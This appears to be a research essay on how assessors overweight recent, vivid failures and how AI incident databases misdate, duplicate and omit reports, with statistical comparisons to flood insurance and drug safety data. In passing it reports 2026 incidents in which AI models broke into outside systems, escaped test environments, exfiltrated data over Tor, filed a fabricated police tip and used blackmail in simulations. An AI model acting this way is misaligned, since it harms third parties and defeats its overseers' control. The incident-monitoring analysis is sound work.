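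People moving house could produce the same pattern even if nobody forgot anything, because new residents may count only the floods they have lived through. Consistent with this, insurance returned to normal faster in growing communities. But Gallagher could not see which households dropped their policies, and says that availability could also explain the data. All of these explanations involve discounting older floods, which is a mistake if the true flood risk is constant, as the study assumes.

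A public record may do little to correct the neglect of older events. Homeowners have access to detailed flood maps, but Gallagher (2014) writes in a London School of Economics blog article that they seem less able to use information from many years ago. He contrasts this with a study of a cancer cluster whose cases all occurred within three years, where people's beliefs fitted the full record well. Similarly, a database of AI incidents may not stop assessors from neglecting the older ones.

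Television coverage also affected decisions. Communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did. Within a market, neither distance from the flood nor similarity of flood history changed the size of the increase. Homeowners therefore responded to news of a flood regardless of how relevant it was to them. This resembles the transfer of blame between AI systems with different designs, except that the homeowners were spending their own money.

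It is still unclear whether people bought too much insurance after a flood. Many economists think Americans usually have too little flood insurance. If so, a temporary rise could bring them closer to the right amount. But most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, and some may not have needed the policy.

### Regulators and hazardous waste

Regulators have more information than homeowners, but they also answer to the public. *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) examined 130 sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. It found that political factors and biases in risk perception largely explained how much risk regulators were willing to leave at a site. Their choices were consistent with availability and with anchoring, which is staying too close to a starting figure. Regulators also treated risks to possible future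 residents near a site much like risks to current ones.

Publicity seems to have contributed. In a review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book on the programme, the Independent Institute, an American think tank, notes that perceptions of a risk often depend on how much publicity it gets. Regulators paid more attention to areas with strong environmental groups or higher voter turnout, and as a result sometimes chose projects that saved fewer lives.

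*The Superfund Debate*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Viscusi and Hamilton's book measures benefits mainly by the number of cancer cases prevented. At mining sites, for example, the main danger is often nerve damage from lead. Some decisions that look like responses to public fear may therefore have been responses to harms the calculation omitted. AI regulators could also be criticized for responding to fear if researchers judged their decisions only by harms that are easy to count. Viscusi and Hamilton also compared different sites rather than the same site before and after a news story, so their results do not show how much a single event changes a regulator's decisions.

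### Public opinion after the AI incidents of 2026

Several American polls came out in the three months after developers began disclosing break-ins by their models in July 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported on 8 October that, in a poll by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most respondents believed AI could destroy humanity. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

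These results show that concern was high after the incidents, but not that the incidents raised it. The poll questions covered different things, so a difference between two polls could come from the wording. The polls therefore cannot be used as a before-and-after series, and none of the percentages measures a change in concern.

Two headlines suggest that concern about AI rose. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, and TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported on 19 August that Americans were becoming more concerned. But the main fear in the survey that TechRadar covered was still job loss to AI, which has little to do with break-ins. Concern could have reached a new high in September simply because it had been rising for years.

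To measure the effect of an incident, a pollster would need to ask similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after it. With 1,000 people in each poll and opinion split about evenly, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. When an incident happens during a poll, researchers can compare people interviewed before the news with people interviewed after it. This leaves less time for other events to affect opinion, although people who answer early may differ from those who answer late.

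Forecasting websites may date changes in experts' opinions more precisely than a repeat of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would, because they record when each person changes an estimate. The results would depend on the question, though. A forecast of deaths from AI by 2050 might barely move after a break-in that hurt nobody, even if the same forecasters had sharply raised their estimates of how often models attack real systems.

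### Self-driving car crashes

A better survey series exists for self-driving cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) had been asking American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, and was still 71% in early 2019.

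The crash is a plausible cause of the rise, but a Tesla driver using the car's driver-assistance system also died that March. The survey figure was unstable even without such events, falling from 78% to 63% during 2017, so a 10-point rise is less remarkable than it would be if the figure normally changed by 1 or 2 points.

The crash was also evidence about safety, unlike one patient's blood clot. American roads have roughly one death for every 85 million miles driven, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million. A death after so few miles was a good reason to think worse of Uber's cars. It was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, but the AAA question did not separate Uber's cars from the others.

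Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing about a week after the crash. In 2023 California's motor vehicle regulator suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so it may have been responding partly to the company's conduct after the crash. Comparing dates alone could not separate the effect of that conduct from the effect of the crash.

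### Bias, learning and pressure

A change in decisions or opinions after a striking event may reflect bias, a sensible response to evidence or a reaction to public pressure. How long the change lasts can help to distinguish these. When people use evidence correctly, their later revisions should average out to zero, because their estimates should already include any correction they could predict. If assessors raise their estimates after nearly every publicised failure and then drift back without learning anything new, they are making an error at some point. The same applies to homeowners who buy insurance after a flood and drop it years later, although the risk has not changed.

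This test doesn't show which decision was wrong. The homeowner may have bought unnecessary insurance after the flood or been unwise to drop it later. The test also requires many events, since a single estimate may fall for good reasons. For example, a year of heavy use without another break-in is evidence that break-ins are rarer than they seemed. A lasting change doesn't prove good judgement either, as the long decline in warfarin prescribing suggests.

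Pressure can change decisions even when beliefs stay the same. In an earlier study of doctors in Florida, Ly found that colleagues of a doctor named in an injury report briefly ordered more scans. They may have thought disease more likely or wanted protection against lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits is a less likely explanation for the extra embolism tests, because patients cannot sue doctors at veterans' hospitals for malpractice.

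An AI developer that delays a model after a break-in could likewise be reacting to the evidence, to its customers or to a regulator. To separate its assessors' beliefs from these pressures, the developer could ask them for private risk estimates at regular intervals and keep those estimates apart from release decisions. Researchers could also compare incidents that were similarly severe but received different amounts of publicity, perhaps because one was reported on a busy news day. If estimates rose much more after the more publicized incidents, publicity would be the likely cause.

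## Incident records: how reports of AI failures arrive and are pooled

Even an unbiased assessor could give recent or striking failures too much weight if the records they rely on misdate some failures, repeat others and leave out the dull ones. Few assessors see an AI system fail firsthand. Most learn about failures from announcements, news stories and public databases, which pick up some kinds of failure far more readily than others.

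### From a failure to a database entry

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a failure must pass to enter a public database:

- detection: the harm happens, and somebody could notice it
- attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure
- recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives
- disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it
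- capture: the database picks up the report
- scope: the report fits the database's definitions

The break-ins that Anthropic announced in July 2026 nearly went unnoticed. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It found the break-ins in its own test logs, which it searched because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earliest break-in dated from April, so a developer that deleted its logs after a month would have missed it.

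Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems. On 16 July, the company wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The public did not learn which developer's models were responsible until 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that they were its own.

The effects of the filters multiply. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a dull one has a 50% chance. The dramatic failure then has a 53% chance of reaching the database, and the dull one has a 1.6% chance. If both kinds happened equally often, the database would contain about 34 dramatic failures for every dull one.

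According to the framework, the failures most likely to reach the databases are sudden, novel and plainly due to AI, and they harm English speakers who can make themselves heard. Examples include a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media and a fatal self-driving car crash. Algorithmic bias has a moderate chance of being recorded if somebody takes the case to court. Slow harm spread across many people has the lowest chance. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the operator eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. This ranking is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody has a complete list of AI failures to compare the databases with.

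### Who supplies the reports

The AI Incident Database relies on people sending in articles. Around May 2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors happen to read about a failure and submit the article, although some search systematically. Human editors decide which articles to accept and how to group them.

With so few people involved, their interests can shape the record. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents from the database. Seven concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues note that this focus could be an artefact, since a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. An assessor who concluded from the seven entries that gunfire detection fails unusually often might be mistaking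 the editors' interest in the topic for a high failure rate.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news service supplies clusters of related articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Around the same time, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its filters also let through trend stories and accounts of possible weaknesses. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail and cheated, although nobody outside the laboratory was harmed. People select the incidents at AIAAIC, as they do at the AI Incident Database.

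Developers have rarely supplied reports themselves. The AI Incident Database began labelling official responses from developers and operators in 2023. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this label, but 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators instead. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents in their filings to the American securities regulator. Anthropic's detailed disclosures are therefore unusual, and they probably give it more database entries than an equally fallible developer that never searched its logs. Ranking developers by number of incidents would partly measure how open they are.

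Outside evaluators can also find failures. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving one of its test systems through the anonymity network Tor. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert. The contrast with Anthropic's break-ins suggests that monitoring tests as they run can greatly shorten the delay.

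### Legal duties to report

Legal reporting duties could bring in reports of failures that no journalist would cover. But the main rules for AI mainly cover serious harm, and the reports go to officials.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
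| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53, frontier models | Catastrophic harm; theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
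| New York's RAISE Act, frontier models, from 2027 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | State authorities |

As the classification framework points out, nobody has to combine the EU's two streams of reports or publish them, and neither American law requires public disclosure. The reporting thresholds also leave out failures that matter to an assessor. Nobody was killed or injured in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, so California's reporting duty would probably not have covered them. A regulator who sees only the official reports and an outside expert who sees only the news could therefore judge the same model quite differently, even if both weigh their evidence correctly.

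### Three incidents, sixteen reports and one date

Anthropic's July announcement became entries 1627, 1628 and 1629 in the AI Incident Database. *Incident 1628* (2026) covers a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test. The package ran on 15 real systems. The editors attached 16 reports to the entry. Twelve are news stories about the announcement, two are broader articles about AI break-ins, and two are Anthropic's own reports from July and September.

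This grouping keeps readers from mistaking sixteen articles for sixteen incidents. The twelve news stories all depend on the same announcement and add little to it. The September report added a closer reading of the transcripts and new tests. The sixteen reports therefore seem to contain about two rounds of investigation, both by the developer whose model caused the incident.

Most of the headlines refer to all three break-ins, so anyone adding up the reports under the three entries could count many articles three times. The editors anticipated this problem with Anthropic's September report and prepared one abridged version, which they linked to all the relevant entries, by then four.

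Anthropic did not say when the package incident happened, only that the earliest of the three break-ins dated from April. The editors therefore entered 30 July, the day of the announcement, as the incident date and explained this in a note. The rule is reasonable, but an analyst who downloads and plots the dates may never read the note.

The error is larger for the fourth entry. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic missed it at first because its initial search left out a separate batch of transcripts. The company disclosed the break-in in September, and the AI Incident Database lists it under that month, so it appears to be the latest of the four break-ins even though it happened first.

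The OECD's monitor grouped the events differently, covering the three July disclosures in a single entry dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described them again one day earlier, so the entry probably stems from coverage of that post. Because the monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, later coverage of an old event can create a new entry.

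### The false police tip

Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, caused an incident in July that stayed hidden until late September. The company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

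The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company disclosed it on 9 October, along with several other unintended actions by its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. By these dates, though, the company took 72 days to find the tip and 11 to announce it, so most of the delay came from poor detection.

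Both the police and Anthropic had a record of the tip all that time. An officer who read it might still not have identified the failure, because a vague message from a supposed witness gives no sign that an AI system wrote it. Failures that look like ordinary human behaviour may be almost impossible for outsiders to attribute to an AI system, which leaves the developer's logs as the only practical way to find them.

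### Old failures that look new

The table compares when these five incidents happened with when the public heard about them.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | By early September | 9 September |
| Three break-ins, including the malicious package | April to July | 24 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

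An assessor who followed the news would have seen no failures in the first half of the year and then five in ten weeks. This cluster mostly reflects when Anthropic searched its logs. All five incidents happened before the company began its review on 23 July, so none of them is evidence about whether the fixes it announced that month worked. Even without a psychological recency effect, an assessor might have mistakenly concluded from the dates of the reports that Anthropic's models were getting worse or that the fixes had failed.

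Such delays are common. *Whose Risks Count?* pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and could establish when the harm began for only 4,276. Where both dates were known, the database date was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of these incidents the gap was more than 485 days. The method exaggerates some of these gaps because it uses 1 January as the start date when only the year is known. An assessor can't correct for the delay when the start date is unknown.

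How much the delay matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. *Whose Risks Count?* compared incidents with companies' earlier risk disclosures, and its main results hardly changed when it used the later dates throughout. A four-month delay matters much more to an assessor judging whether a model released in the spring is safer than its predecessor.

The date of disclosure is still useful for studying whether an incident changed experts' opinions, because it is the first day they could have heard about it. Studying whether models are becoming safer requires the date the incident happened, so a database that records only one of these dates will mislead researchers working on the other question.

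### What the number of reports measures

The AI Incident Database's designers intended the number of reports under an incident as a rough indicator of interest. In March 2025, it ranged from 1 to 58 per incident. Richards and colleagues concluded that it does not measure media attention, because a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident. One of these contributors said they stop searching when further articles no longer add anything new or interesting, or when they run out of time.

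That account comes from one person in an informal conversation, but either stopping rule would distort the count. If contributors stop when articles become repetitive, the count reflects how many new details emerged and understates the publicity of a simple, widely covered event. If they stop when they run out of time, it reflects how busy they were. Entry 1628 doesn't fit the first rule well, since a dozen of its reports cover the same announcement.

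The database had three reports on the January break-in and sixteen on the malicious package. The break-in may have received less attention, perhaps because it was the fourth such story in six weeks, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish this. They are even weaker evidence that the break-in was less serious. Researchers who want to test whether publicity sways assessors would do better to count articles in a news archive, using the same search for every incident.

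### Combining databases

Assessors sometimes pool several databases to cover more failures, but the databases count incidents differently. The classification framework team searched for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The almost tenfold rise in raw entries suggests that the problem grew quickly, but the remaining cases are too few to show any trend.

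A single entry can also cover many people. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The team estimated that those 12 entries covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, almost entirely because of two of them. Counting entries would give either of these two the same weight as an entry about a single suicide.

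The largest database tends to dominate a pooled collection. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, after excluding duplicates. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Patterns in such a collection will largely reflect which news sources the OECD chose and how its software sorts reports.

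Merging also requires deciding when two records describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* first joins records that share an article or an identification number. A language model then compares records with similar wording whose dates are within 45 days of each other. It is instructed to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because a wrong merge erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This is sensible, but famous incidents have more records, and so more opportunities for duplicates to survive.

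The 45-day limit also means that if one database listed the Opus 4.6 break-in under January and another under September, the two records would be compared only if they shared an article. And there is no neat way to merge the OECD's single entry on the July disclosures with three separate entries in the AI Incident Database.

Despite these problems, the team behind the classification framework argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm, because so many failures go unreported. This seems right for slow or hidden harms, but less convincing for rare and heavily publicised failures, where most cases may already be on record and duplicates could push the count above the true number. Comparing counts between these two kinds would be especially misleading.

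### How pooled reports reach safety assessments

Safety assessors learn of some incidents from the risk reports that developers publish periodically. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic report that corrected the company's previous one, which had called a risk very low. The new report also covers contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the access path had been open for several weeks. An assessor who already counted this incident when it first came to light should not count it again after reading the risk report, although new details about its causes could still matter.

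Broader reviews use the same incidents less directly. The classification framework cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, among others, to show that monitoring of AI harm currently relies on raw counts from news-fed databases. When the framework's researchers surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, 95% said they would use other people's estimates of incident trends if the methods were sound. A duplicate left in a database could therefore affect many assessments whose writers never see the original articles.

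The AISI incident shows how easily reports of the same failure accumulate. AISI reported it on 4 August. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published an account of incidents that two outside testing partners had found, probably including this one. Anthropic described the AISI incident again on 31 August, alongside its own break-ins from July. An expert who reads all three documents and then a review that cites them could get the impression that failures occurred steadily throughout August.

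Pooling can also hide differences between incidents. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped the summer's incidents together although they involved different failures. OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, whereas Anthropic's used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. An assessor who files both under "AI break-ins" gets a higher incident count but loses track of which safeguard failed.

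Counting events instead of documents would prevent much of this. For each event, an assessor could note when it happened, when it became public and who investigated it. AISI's report and Anthropic's publications of 30 July, 31 August and 9 September would then count as five events: the three break-ins from the July announcement, the one from January and the AISI incident. The 31 August post would add no events.

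## Statistical studies of pooled reports: from counts to rates

Removing duplicates and trend stories leaves an assessor with a count of incidents, which is still not a rate. Suppose a database lists ten cases of coding agents wiping customers' files in one year and thirty in the next. The agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them more, or more of the victims may have gone to a journalist. The count is the product of three quantities:

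reported failures = exposure × failure rate × reporting chance

Here exposure is the number of sessions, the failure rate is the share of sessions that go wrong, and the reporting chance is the share of failures that reach the database. The table uses invented figures to show how the count of reports could change over three years.

| Year | Sessions | Failures per 10,000 sessions | Failures | Reporting chance | Reported failures |
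|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 3 million | 0.5 | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 3 | 3 million | 1 | 300 | 5% | 15 |

In the second year, the failure rate halves but the count triples. In the third, the rate doubles but the count halves because journalists have lost interest. An assessor who saw only the last column would be wrong both times about whether the failure rate had risen or fallen.

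To compare years, the assessor needs to know only how much the reporting chance changed. If it had stayed at 10%, the counts would have been 10, 15 and 30, and dividing them by the number of sessions would have given the right trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* relies on this when it compares two periods, since a constant bias cancels out. But the reporting chance for AI failures may change a lot from year to year.

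Reporting is probably steadier for driverless cars, because American operators must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. The regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The framework's researchers estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes therefore nearly doubled, while the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

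The mileage estimate is the weak point. The researchers estimated the industry's 2025 mileage by scaling up the miles announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry (49% and 68%). Using each estimate separately would give about 234 million or 137 million miles, and 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both rates are below 9.4, so the fall in the crash rate looks real, although easier routes could explain some of it.

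### Chatbots and self-harm

No official register exists for harmful chatbot conversations. The framework's main case study is about how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support.

Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Only six of the 12 describe individual cases; three are reports of safety tests, and three are broad accounts covering many users. The framework's software does not infer a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, so the two entries from 2024 are too few.

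The researchers therefore estimated the number of harmful conversations from usage data:

- They combined the number of ChatGPT users with ChatGPT's share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American. This gave about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
- They multiplied the users by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
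- They multiplied the conversations by the share of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's tests of its models. This share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

The number of users has little effect on this fall. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by OpenAI's percentages, so the harm per conversation is an average of those percentages, weighted toward busier months. The percentages come from tests on "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI published none for the models it offered before GPT-4o. If the models do better in ordinary conversations than in these tests, the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are too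 high, though the ratio between the two years might still be about right.

It is a bigger leap to apply one company's figures to every chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT accounted for 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025, and the other chatbots kept responding badly 60% of the time. The overall share of bad responses would then be

0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 43%

Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but to about 0.71 of its earlier level instead of 0.55. However, the average can fall even while the risk to one group grows. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Companion chatbots such as Character AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Character AI's monthly users rose from 28 million to 45 million between the two years. If its responses to teenagers got worse, these estimates would not show it.

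### How certain is the classification?

The researchers classify a trend as "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and as "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling. For the self-harm case, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then simulated many possible values, and the trend was mitigating in 58.6% of the simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%.

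On the same assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 84%, not 58.6%. Harm per conversation clearly falls in about 82% of the simulated cases and clearly rises in about 14%. The framework subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable, and divides it between the two categories in proportion. This cautious rule gives a high "unclassifiable" figure whenever the direction is in doubt.

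The simulation also draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If they had overestimated the number of users by 50%, both estimates would be too high by the same factor, and harm per conversation would not change. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's percentages describe real conversations on all chatbots, and the factor of 2 is only a rough guess at how far off they might be.

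Total yearly harm still rose by a factor of about 1.7, because the number of relevant conversations tripled, but the trend reversed during 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, American users had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and roughly 140,000 by July 2025. By December the number had fallen to about 29,000, because the newer models responded badly much less often. An assessment of the current models should therefore give the later months more weight, but an estimate of the total harm done in 2025 should count the whole year.

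### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators also must work with voluntary reports, often without knowing how many people took each drug. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the databases hold reports about people who took a drug, with no comparison group who took none. Researchers therefore compare the reports with each other. *Disproportionality analysis* checks whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

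The same arithmetic can be used for AI agents. Suppose a database holds 2,100 reports of failures, 100 of them about agent A.

| | Deleted files | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 80 |
| All other agents | 100 | 1,900 |

The *reporting odds ratio* compares the two rows:

(20 / 80) / (100 / 1,900) = 4.75

The odds that a report concerns deleted files are almost five times as high for agent A as for the other agents. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 8.1. Agent A meets a common threshold for a signal, given in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), which requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1.

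This method works without the number of sessions, because agent A's sessions affect both numbers in its row equally and so cancel out. Publicity that makes people report all of agent A's failures more often cancels out too. However, agent A's overall failure rate largely cancels out as well. If every type of failure became three times as common in agent A, its row would become 60 and 240, and the ratio would still be 4.75. If its developer halved the other failures and left the deletions unchanged, the row would become 20 and 40, and the ratio would double to 9.5 even though the agent had become safer.

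A high ratio therefore shows only that deletions make up an unusually large share of the reports about agent A. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against using such ratios to calculate how common a side effect is or to rank drugs by safety. Studies that compared the ratios with properly measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations, even for selected side effects.

A surge of reports about a familiar problem can also hide a new one. If news coverage raised the other agents' deletion reports from 100 to 500, agent A's ratio would drop from 4.75 to 0.95 and the signal would disappear, although nothing about agent A had changed. Drug researchers call this *competition bias* or masking. *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals* (Pariente, Didailler and colleagues, 2010) used French reports to study whether known side effects raise the threshold for detecting new ones.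 When analysts suspect masking, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the reports that may be causing it.

A database with thousands of drugs and side effects also produces many signals by chance. Regulators therefore use the method as a first screen, then read the individual reports before drawing conclusions. Tan and colleagues argue for estimating each signal's strength and uncertainty, instead of only sorting drugs into signals and non-signals. For example, a ratio of about 1.5 counts as a signal whether its interval is 1.05 to 4.95 or 1.45 to 1.65, but the estimate with the narrower interval is far more reliable.

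### What happens after a safety alert

*Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by publicity or a wider search rather than by more failures. French researchers looked for it in their national database by comparing reports before and after four safety alerts. Before an alert about heart valve damage from the drug pergolide, the database held no reports of such damage. Afterwards it held 63, including five about patients whose damage had occurred before the alert.

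The effect also seems to have spread to related drugs. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a statin used to lower cholesterol, reports of severe muscle breakdown in people taking other statins rose from 25 to 63, and the reporting odds ratio rose from 5.8 to 9.4. But the ratio doesn't always rise with the number of reports. Reports of tuberculosis with the drug infliximab rose from two to seven after an alert, while the ratio fell from about 1,500 to 430, though both of these ratios were very uncertain.

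Stimulated reports can be accurate. Doctors who read the pergolide alert may have recognised real damage that they would otherwise have missed. The new count would then be closer to the true number of cases than the old one, but the rise would not show that the drug had become more dangerous. The same applies to the break-ins that Anthropic found by searching its test logs.

*Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (2008) measured the chance that a case of severe muscle breakdown in a statin user was reported. It multiplied the rate of such cases, taken from a separate study, by national statin use and compared the result with the number of reports. For cerivastatin, the estimated chance rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after a warning letter to doctors. That rise would have multiplied reports by about 2.4 with no change in the drug's use or danger. The chance also differed between statins, from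 5.0% for atorvastatin to 31.2% for cerivastatin, so two equally dangerous drugs could have had report counts that differed sixfold.

### Why other studies found little effect

Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, studied a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. They compared reports to the FDA before and after alerts about 100 drugs. As a control, they assigned 43 of these drugs a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. Comparing the six months before and after each date, they found that reports rose by at least 50% after 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 sham dates.

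They also examined reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts, in the year before and the year after each alert. Reports rose by at least 50% after 17 of 61 real alerts and 33 of 61 sham ones. The median change was a fall of about 5% after the real alerts and a rise of 59% after the sham ones. Taken literally, this suggests that alerts reduce reporting.

The timing is a more plausible explanation, because the year after each sham alert was also the year before the real one. If a growing number of reports had prompted the FDA to issue the alert, reports would rise after the sham date and already be high by the real one. Doctors may also have prescribed less of a drug after its alert, but Hoffman and colleagues had no data on drug use to check this.

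The study also required at least five reports of the side effect in the quarter before the alert, so a case like pergolide, with no earlier reports, would not have qualified. A private company, AdverseEvents, Inc., funded the work and employed four of the five authors. The results are good evidence that most alerts don't cause an obvious jump in reports, but weaker evidence that alerts have no effect.

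Hoffman and colleagues list several exceptions in this study, side effects for which reports rose sharply after an alert. Most were heart and blood vessel problems, but they also included suicidality and hostility. In *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, reports rose after an alert for 11 of 31 drugs and fell or stayed level for the other 20. In a separate analysis of 16 FDA alerts, reports of the named side effect rose substantially after four, and some of the largest increases involved drugs that were the subject of many legal claims.

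Lawyers' effect on adverse event reporting is uncertain. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) analysed 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs that lawyers had targeted in advertisements. The number of reports was associated with FDA safety actions and Google searches, but not with the advertising, according to the law blog post *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting* (Schachtman Law). However, Brennan (2019), in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*, describes a letter in which two FDA officials said that reports linked to litigation can affect how signals are detected.

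Since the effect varies so much, an assessor can't correct AI incident counts by dividing them all by the same number. The most vivid failures may need the largest correction. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that people may report highly salient events such as suicidality more readily than less conspicuous ones. People could likewise report a chatbot's bad response to a suicidal user more readily than its bad advice about a tax return.

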